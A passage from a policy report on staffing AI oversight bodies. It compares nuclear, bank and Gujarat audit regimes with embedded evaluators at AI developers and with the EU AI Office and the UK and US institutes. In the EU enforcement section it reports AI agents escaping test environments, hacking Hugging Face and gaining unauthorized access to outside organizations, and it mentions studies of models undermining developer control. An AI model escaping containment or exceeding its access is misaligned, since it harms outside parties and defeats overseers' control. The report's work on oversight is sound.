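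The banks probably responded more because their supervisors could demand changes while the banks were still making loans. A tax team reviews a return the company has already filed, and when it rejects a claim, much of what the company then pays is tax it owed anyway. A resident team at an AI developer would be more like the bank supervisors if it could delay a release until the developer had fixed a fault. If it could only comment on finished safety reports, the developer might write those reports to leave room for negotiation.

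### Staff per nuclear plant and per bank

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permanently bases at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, and will continue to do so under rules it adopted in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Specialists from regional offices also visit. Resident and regional inspectors together were expected to spend 2,012 hours a year on routine inspections at a typical site with two reactors (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*).

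The new rules cut those hours by 38 percent, to about 1,245 a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners also decided to hold a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, according to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. That could lower the total to about 1,130 hours a year if nothing else changed.

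The teams for large banks are much bigger. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of JPMorgan Chase's regulators, told the Senate Banking Committee that it had about 65 examiners on site at the bank. That figure is old and leaves out the Federal Reserve's supervisors.

The table converts inspection hours into FTEs on the assumption that one person works 1,800 hours a year.

| Staff | Unit overseen | Number |
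|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspectors | One plant | At least 2 people |
| All routine nuclear inspection before the 2026 cut | Site with two reactors | 2,012 hours, or 1.1 FTEs |
| All routine nuclear inspection after the cut | Site with two reactors | About 1,245 hours, or 0.7 FTEs |
| Comptroller's examiners at JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | One bank | About 65 people |

Inspection hours greatly understate the staff a regulator needs. Even if the two resident inspectors did all the routine inspections themselves, that work would have filled only 56 percent of their time before the cut and would fill 35 percent after it. Inspectors also watch daily operations, respond to events, write reports and train. Anyone using the nuclear figures to plan an AI regulator should therefore start from the number of staff rather than inspection hours.

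The nuclear figures are also per plant, not per company, so an operator with five plants has at least ten resident inspectors. The posts are not always filled. Seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026).

These numbers don't show how many staff are enough. King justifies the cut by pointing out that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, while inspection hours fell by only 7 percent. But steady inspection may be one reason the plants improved. King accepts that these trends cannot show exactly how many hours the NRC needs. The effects of the cut will not show this either, because it applies to every plant and leaves no comparison group.

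An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find," including significant safety problems. That is a reason to keep independent inspectors even in an industry with a good record, though one employee's account is not enough to establish how often inspectors find problems the plants missed.

### Examiners who go easy on local banks

The main objection to permanent supervision is that resident staff come to see things as the firm does. They meet the same managers every week, depend on them for information and may hope to work for the firm. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator starts to serve the firms it oversees.

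The best evidence on lenient supervisors comes from smaller US banks, where state and federal examiners take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months, under a 1994 law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner judged the same bank. The bank's condition does not determine whose turn it is, so on average both should find it equally healthy.

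Federal and state examiners rated the same bank differently. Examiners grade banks from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. In the 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, which suggests that federal examiners made banks admit to problems and deal with them.

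States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and failed banks there sold at a larger discount, so leniency may have done harm. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank, because states differ in many other ways.

In the study, state examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests they worried that a crackdown would hurt the local economy. They were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study does not support the common explanation that examiners are lenient because they want jobs at the banks, though an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), named capture by the industry as a partial cause.

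These examiners visited banks but were not stationed in them, so the study cannot show that daily contact makes supervisors lenient. It suggests two other risks for AI oversight. A government that hosts a leading developer has an economic reason to be lenient with it, wherever its inspectors work. And inspectors who lack the skill to challenge an engineer may accept the company's account even if they feel no loyalty to it.

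### Rotation, outside review and cooling-off rules

The usual remedies are to move supervisors between firms, have outsiders check their work, and make supervisors wait before joining a firm they supervised. There is little good evidence on any of these remedies.

Rotation breaks up close relationships but also loses knowledge of the firm. The studies of closed bank offices suggest that this loss can outweigh the benefit, and Indonesia's tax officers may have become more effective as they got to know their firms. An agency could limit the loss by replacing one person at a time. If a team of six replaced one member every six months, each would stay for three years, and at least five of the six would always have some experience of the firm.

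The NRC tracks the objectivity of its resident inspectors by measuring how varied their experience is. In 2025 that measure received the worst rating, red, which Aird attributes to a government shutdown and expects to be temporary. Varied experience may help inspectors stay independent, but the measure doesn't show whether they judge their own plant more leniently than an outsider would.

The evidence for outside review is somewhat stronger. Before the 1994 law, federal and state examiners both examined the banks in the rotation in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once the two began to alternate. A stricter outside examiner thus seems to help more when present at every examination than at every other one.

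The NRC's experience also suggests that central guidance can reduce differences between inspectors. Its regional offices once differed widely in how many minor problems they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. The gap narrowed after the agency gave inspectors common guidance and training, though King says that other changes contributed and that the effect of the training fades as staff leave.

The NRC's new rules shift some work from regional specialists to resident inspectors and make regional inspections smaller and less frequent. This keeps the residents fully occupied and saves travel, but it may weaken outside review because fewer people from outside the plant will see what the residents see.

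An AI regulator could measure how much its resident teams miss by sending a second team to examine the same material without seeing the first team's findings. Suppose the residents report ten problems and the outsiders report eight, with four on both lists. The residents found half of what the outsiders found, so they probably found about half of all the problems, which puts the total at around 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when some problems, such as well-hidden violations, are hard for both teams to find.

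The case for cooling-off rules is weaker, since Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of a bank job made examiners lenient. The temptation may be stronger for examiners of AI developers, which can offer much higher salaries than governments. But a long waiting period would discourage the engineers a regulator most needs to recruit. Suppose an engineer could earn $300,000 more a year at a developer, plans to spend three years at the agency and must then wait an extra year. The wait raises the pay the engineer gives up from $900,000 to $1.2 million. The agency could reduce that deterrent by paying former staff during the waiting period, but the money would have to come out of its staffing budget.

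## Private auditors in place of public inspectors

A government that can't hire enough engineers can require developers to use private auditors instead. Third-party auditors already check company accounts, food safety and factory conditions. In most of these markets the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from Gujarat, where the environmental regulator from the inspection experiment also let researchers change how plants' auditors were hired.

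### Gujarat's auditors under two sets of rules

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row.

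Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat $900 per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

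Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table covers all pollutants and is derived from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
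| Within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Violations that auditors hid | 65% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors volunteering for the reformed system cannot explain the drop.

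About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. For a common measure of organic pollution in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

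The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was also not significant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also raise the estimate. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, though those plants had long records of violations and their readings were probably genuine.

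### Which parts of the reform worked

Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. There is weaker evidence on two of the parts.

When auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the first year. Reported pollution did not jump similarly at plants under the old rules. The bonus is the most likely cause, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on repeat measurements is more tentative. Late in the experiment, the researchers began to repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, and auditors whose readings had recently been repeated became more accurate at such plants.

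Extra income alone did not make auditors honest, since the same firms kept misreporting at other plants. There is no separate evidence on random assignment or the central fund. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats the readings. If nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can take a bribe. A fee that does not cover the work gives auditors a reason to skip it.

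A government that copied only one part of the package therefore shouldn't expect an 80 percent fall in false reports. Auditors misreported widely even while the three-year limit on using the same auditor was in place.

### Factory audits for global brands

Many Western brands use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what makes these auditors report more violations. According to Human Rights Watch, their data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. In a 2021 summary, Hugill, Short and Toffel report that auditors found fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also found fewer when the team had visited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

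Nobody assigned these audits at random, so buyers may have paid for audits of the suppliers they distrusted most. A factory may also have fixed its problems by the time a team returned. The result on payment is still credible because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment. Auditors also told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails.

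*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with more academic qualifications did not. An AI regulator could therefore consider training in auditing when deciding whom to accredit, and might be wrong to accept a doctorate in machine learning as proof that someone can audit a developer.

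### Illinois and the embedded evaluators

The governor of Illinois signed a law on frontier AI in July 2026, modeled on measures in California and New York (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires annual audits of developers' safety practices by independent third parties (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

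Legal independence is not enough, since Gujarat's audit firms were also separate companies. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois will recreate the incentives of Gujarat's old system. The state could avoid this by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. But random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organizations can audit a frontier developer and many of them already work with one.

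Some developers have started sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had given staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

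The right to redact has already proved important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

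Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which may give it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

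In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, which cover a six-week project. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member on the project and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

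| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the work | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed rules | Random draw | Central fund | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Plant and regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee | No announced system | The public, after redactions |
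| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No announced system | No settled standard |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee | No announced system | The public, after redactions; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees everything |

METR and Transluce have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but the developer still decides whether to invite them back. An evaluator that depends on access for its research may hesitate to publish a damaging report.

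Rules on evidence can also limit what the public learns. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can say when the company has declined to confirm something.

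OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the company's new AI safety program falls far short of that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise but welcomes the program because the partners are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

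### The case for private auditors

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set safety goals for AI and license private regulators, and that AI companies be required to buy oversight from one of them. They argue that public officials lack the specialized knowledge to write detailed rules, while competing private regulators would have a reason to invent better and cheaper methods. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate it.

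Events in 2026 support the argument about speed. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, METR's team had access by mid-October, and METR published its first assessment under the arrangement on 5 November. The audits in Illinois will start about a year and a half after the governor signed the law.

Private evaluators also have scarce skills and experience. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch some of the worst risks, which may arise while the company is using the model internally and may depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. This is a good argument for access during development, though public inspectors could use that access too.

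The argument about competition is the weakest. Gujarat's audit firms competed hard for plants' business by offering low prices and favorable reports. Competition should improve auditing only if auditors win work by being accurate. A government would have to measure their accuracy, or at least pay someone independent to do so.

### The case for public inspection of sensitive tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine regulated settings outside AI and proposes a division of work. Private auditors could examine a developer's management and security, and test models through the interface customers use. Public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. The paper bases this on the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying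 developers' claims.

METR's redacted assessment strengthens the case for public inspectors. A nonprofit whose main power is publication loses much of its influence when it can't publish its evidence. A public inspector bound to secrecy can still use the same evidence to order a change or open a case without showing it to competitors.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority of a regulator. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. A government agency could have the same problem, since it would probably recruit from the same small community. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can revoke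 any powers it has granted METR, while developers cannot revoke an inspector's legal right of access.

### The public staff that private auditors still need

An agency that relied on private auditors would still need staff to accredit them, check their training, finances and relationships with developers, and withdraw accreditation from any who broke the rules. Gujarat certified its auditors before the reform, but this did little to stop false reports because nobody routinely repeated the measurements.

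Repeating a sample of an auditor's work is more efficient when the auditor has several clients. In the earlier example, a perfect check of ten of a developer's 50 test results had a 69 percent chance of catching at least one of five false ones. If an auditor falsified five results at each of three developers and the agency checked ten at each, the chance would rise to 97 percent. The auditor could then lose its accreditation and all its clients, so it risks losing more than one client's fee.

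Finally, public officials have to act on auditors' findings. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the sample. More honest audits probably reduced pollution because plant operators knew the regulator might act on them. An auditor can report that an AI developer skipped a test, but the agency still needs case handlers and litigators to prove the violation and defend a penalty in court.

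In an example with invented numbers, ten developers each need 50 tests a year, and each test takes an engineer three weeks. At 45 working weeks a year, the tests require about 33 full-time engineers. If private auditors did the tests and the agency repeated a fifth of them, the agency would need about seven. It would need 26 or 27 fewer engineers but just as many case handlers and litigators, plus extra staff for accreditation. The seven engineers would also need the skill to repeat the most difficult tests, so the agency would still compete with developers for some of the hardest people to hire.

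## The staff, money and powers AI oversight bodies have now

The European Commission's AI Office is the only body overseeing frontier AI in the EU, the UK and the US that can both examine a developer's models and fine the developer. The British and American institutes test models but cannot penalize developers. New York and California can penalize developers but rely mainly on what developers report to them.

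### What the AI Office can demand

Developers must send the AI Office some information without waiting for a request. A company has to notify the office when it expects a model in training to cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Companies that signed the code of practice also submit a framework describing how they assess and reduce dangers, and later a report on each model's test results and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late. The office does not approve models in advance, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before officials receive its test results.

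Companies must also report serious incidents. In August the office opened confidential channels through which whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model, can send it information, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to risks.

The European Commission can demand more information from a company if it needs it. If the company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, then fine the company if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026). It can also evaluate the model itself or order specific changes. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that officials can interview a company's staff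 during an investigation and can cut off its access to the EU market. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission can punish a company for refusing to cooperate but must rely on national authorities for physical force, as the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman points out (cited by Gardhouse and colleagues). Many member states have been slow to set up those authorities. They had to name a contact point by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). Even a well-staffed national authority could do little to obtain evidence stored on a server in California.

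Models on the market before August 2025 also have more time to comply, generally until August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The extra time matters little for frontier developers, which replace their main models within a year or so.

### How many people enforce the Act

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. About half worked in the regulation and compliance team (34 people) or the AI safety team (38). The other teams work on subjects such as robotics, health and the adoption of AI by European businesses, so the number of staff available for enforcement is much smaller than 145.

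The number of people working on enforcement may be even lower than 72. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that it was only about 35. The two counts may differ because people in the compliance and safety teams also write guidelines, develop tests and advise national authorities.

The two teams also have work beyond frontier models. The office enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices when an AI product's provider also made the underlying model, or when an AI system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, counted well over 100 responsibilities.

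The safety team has the most relevant skills. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The July figure was 38, perhaps because staff left or because the two counts used different definitions. Either way, the team probably has between 20 and 40 technical specialists.

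The office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. By July 2026 it had added about 20.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. McNeil's article, published as enforcement began, instead describes them as a new team that the EU was already adding. The Commission's call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates that about 40 contract posts will open during 2027, but reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment. These are probably the same posts, counted differently. If all 38 went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would grow by 53 percent, from 72 people to 110.

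The call does suggest the office understands what enforcement requires. Besides engineers who can test models, the office wants lawyers with practical experience in investigations or compliance, operations staff to notice missed deadlines, and paralegals to manage case files.

The 60 advisers on the expert panel give the office access to knowledge it could not easily hire. They can suggest questions for a developer, but the office's staff still have to send the questions, read the answers and build a case.

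### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office could not compel developers to answer until 2 August 2026, as Christoph explains. It spent the year before that receiving information and holding what it called "technical compliance dialogues."

The Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Euractiv reported on 26 August only that they went out that week. The Commission asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release.

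The office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. The office was using its new powers partly to follow up on questions that companies had already ignored. Reviewing the answers is a lot of work for a compliance team of 34, and copyright has little to do with catastrophic risk.

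A more serious case began in July, just before the powers took effect, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a report by Euronews.

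Virkkunen confirmed on 14 October that the office had started enforcing the rules but did not name the companies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By late November the European Commission was naming them. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, and that members of the expert panel helped write the questions. Asking about every breach is sensible because the office otherwise knows only about incidents that a company or a victim chose to disclose.

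On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

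This is fast compared with the Irish investigation of Google, which began more than a year after the first complaints. But a case that opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the Commission's case against X would end in late 2028. By then, both developers would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

The office is also considering how outsiders could do some of the examining. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its questions are who should qualify, what they should be able to see, when a company may redact their findings, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators. Under any such system, the office would also have to accredit evaluators.

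### Whether the Act covers internal tests

More staff will not help an oversight body if the law does not cover what they find. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

The companies can reasonably argue that the Act does not cover the two escapes. Both happened during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin believe this exclusion puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. Legislators included it so that researchers could experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product.

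Supporters of a broader reading can cite other duties in the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if everything a company did before release were exempt. The requirement to notify the office about a model still in training also shows that some duties begin before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

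A weaker argument is that the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has reached the real world. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so a developer could reply that it never intended the agent to leave the laboratory.

The argument from development risks seems the strongest, but no court has ruled on it. The exclusion for work before release would be harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when the test took place. The Commission might avoid much of the dispute by building its case around a released model and asking whether the company's risk assessment considered what similar models had done in tests.

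If the companies won, the expected penalty under the Act for this kind of failure would be zero, however many inspectors the office had. This would be a serious gap, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Even if the Commission is right, the uncertainty gives each company another ground for appeal and the office's lawyers more work.

### Institutes that test models but do not enforce rules

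The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the EU's AI Office but no enforcement powers. It is a research directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its web pages. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer gives for the AI Office.

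In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year.

The institute tests the most powerful models before their release. It has no legal right of access, so it depends on developers' willingness to share unreleased models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Developers may share less with testers who could later help to fine them. But a developer can currently ignore the institute's findings without breaking any law.

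The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department. Like the UK institute, it tests models but does not enforce rules, and it has worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024, a small fraction of the UK institute's initial funding. That figure is too old to show the center's current funding.

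Both institutes can still influence developers through test results, which may persuade a company to fix a fault, embarrass it in public or give another government's regulator a reason to investigate. But test reports alone, like the formal notices sent to paper mills, are unlikely to change a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer.

### New York and California

In the US, the states hold the power to penalize frontier developers under AI-specific laws. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee large frontier developers and publish a yearly report. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file a required report or makes false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with revenue of $50 billion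 a year takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the higher maximum for later violations adds almost nothing to the deterrent.

One advantage of placing the office in a financial regulator is that the department already employs people who examine large companies and handle confidential records. It also funds most of its work by charging the firms it supervises, and a similar charge on developers could protect the AI office from yearly budget cuts. But bank examiners cannot judge whether a developer tested a model properly, so the office will need its own engineers or access to someone else's.

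California splits oversight of AI developers between two existing bodies, so the officials who receive developers' reports don't bring the cases. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a subject California asks about more directly than the EU does. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

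California's and New York's enforcement budgets for AI are hard to estimate. California's two bodies have many other duties, so their total budgets are a poor guide to their capacity to oversee AI. New York's office is so new that its eventual size is unclear. Both laws focus on what developers publish and report, which lawyers can check without many engineers. They can easily prove that a report is missing, but a false report may look normal to anyone who cannot examine the model. Illinois will add outside audits from 2028.

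### Why the posts are hard to fill

An oversight body with money for posts may still fail to find suitable people to fill them. Transformer reports that in autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year.

Governments can pay more than the EU does. The US Tech Force, a federal program that hires technology specialists for about two years, offers $150,000 to $200,000, according to CDO Magazine. Even the bottom of that range is higher than the top salary the AI Office was advertising, though the EU's tax advantage narrows the gap. The UK institute can pay more than normal civil service rates. None of them can match what AI companies pay, so they depend on people who want to do public work or expect the experience to help their careers.

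The AI Office loses some of those people because it hires slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Applications for the new contract posts were due by 8 September 2026, but the jobs will open at various times in 2027, so a successful candidate could wait from four months to more than a year.

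The office also recruits from a small pool. Applicants for the contract posts must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a standard selection test. Transformer also reports informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that there were few European AI experts and that many moved to the US or preferred cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

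Contract rules also make long cases harder. The new staff will start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to at most six years. In the earlier example of a case with two years of investigation and three of litigation, an engineer who joined two years before the case opened would have to leave a year before it ended, while the office still had to defend that engineer's technical findings in court.

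Public bodies also compete with each other for staff. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025. The office had recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from the institute, and it hired Simon Möller from Google, so it can attract good people despite its rules. But a specialist who moves from Brussels to London takes expertise from the only regulator in Europe that can fine frontier developers, without adding any to Europe as a whole.

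The UK institute's faster growth suggests that hiring rules matter as well as pay. It was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy, and it reached 250 staff about two years after its launch. However, the institute also had more money and offers researchers work without regulatory duties, which may explain some of the difference. Still, changing the EU's nationality and contract rules would cost far less than matching company salaries.

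### Technical staff per developer

If the UK institute divided its 90 technical staff evenly among about ten frontier developers, each developer would get about nine. The EU's 38-person safety team would provide fewer than four per developer, even if all its members were technical and worked only on those developers. METR's team inside Anthropic is larger than the EU's share per developer, and one regulator's team at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 was larger than the whole EU safety team.

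Developers' own safety teams would be a more direct comparison, but companies rarely publish the size of these teams and do not agree on what counts as safety work. One company may include engineers who filter harmful requests, while another may count only researchers who study how models might escape control. A regulator could address both problems by requiring developers to report safety staff under a common definition. These reports would also show whether a company was cutting its team as its models became more capable.

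The table shows what each body has, with dashes for missing figures. The EU's budget figure and the UK's staff figures date from 2025.

| Body | Powers over frontier developers | Total staff | Technical staff | Budget | Firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict sales, fine up to 3% of turnover | 145, including 72 in compliance and safety | Most of the 38 in the safety team | €46.5 million | All providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
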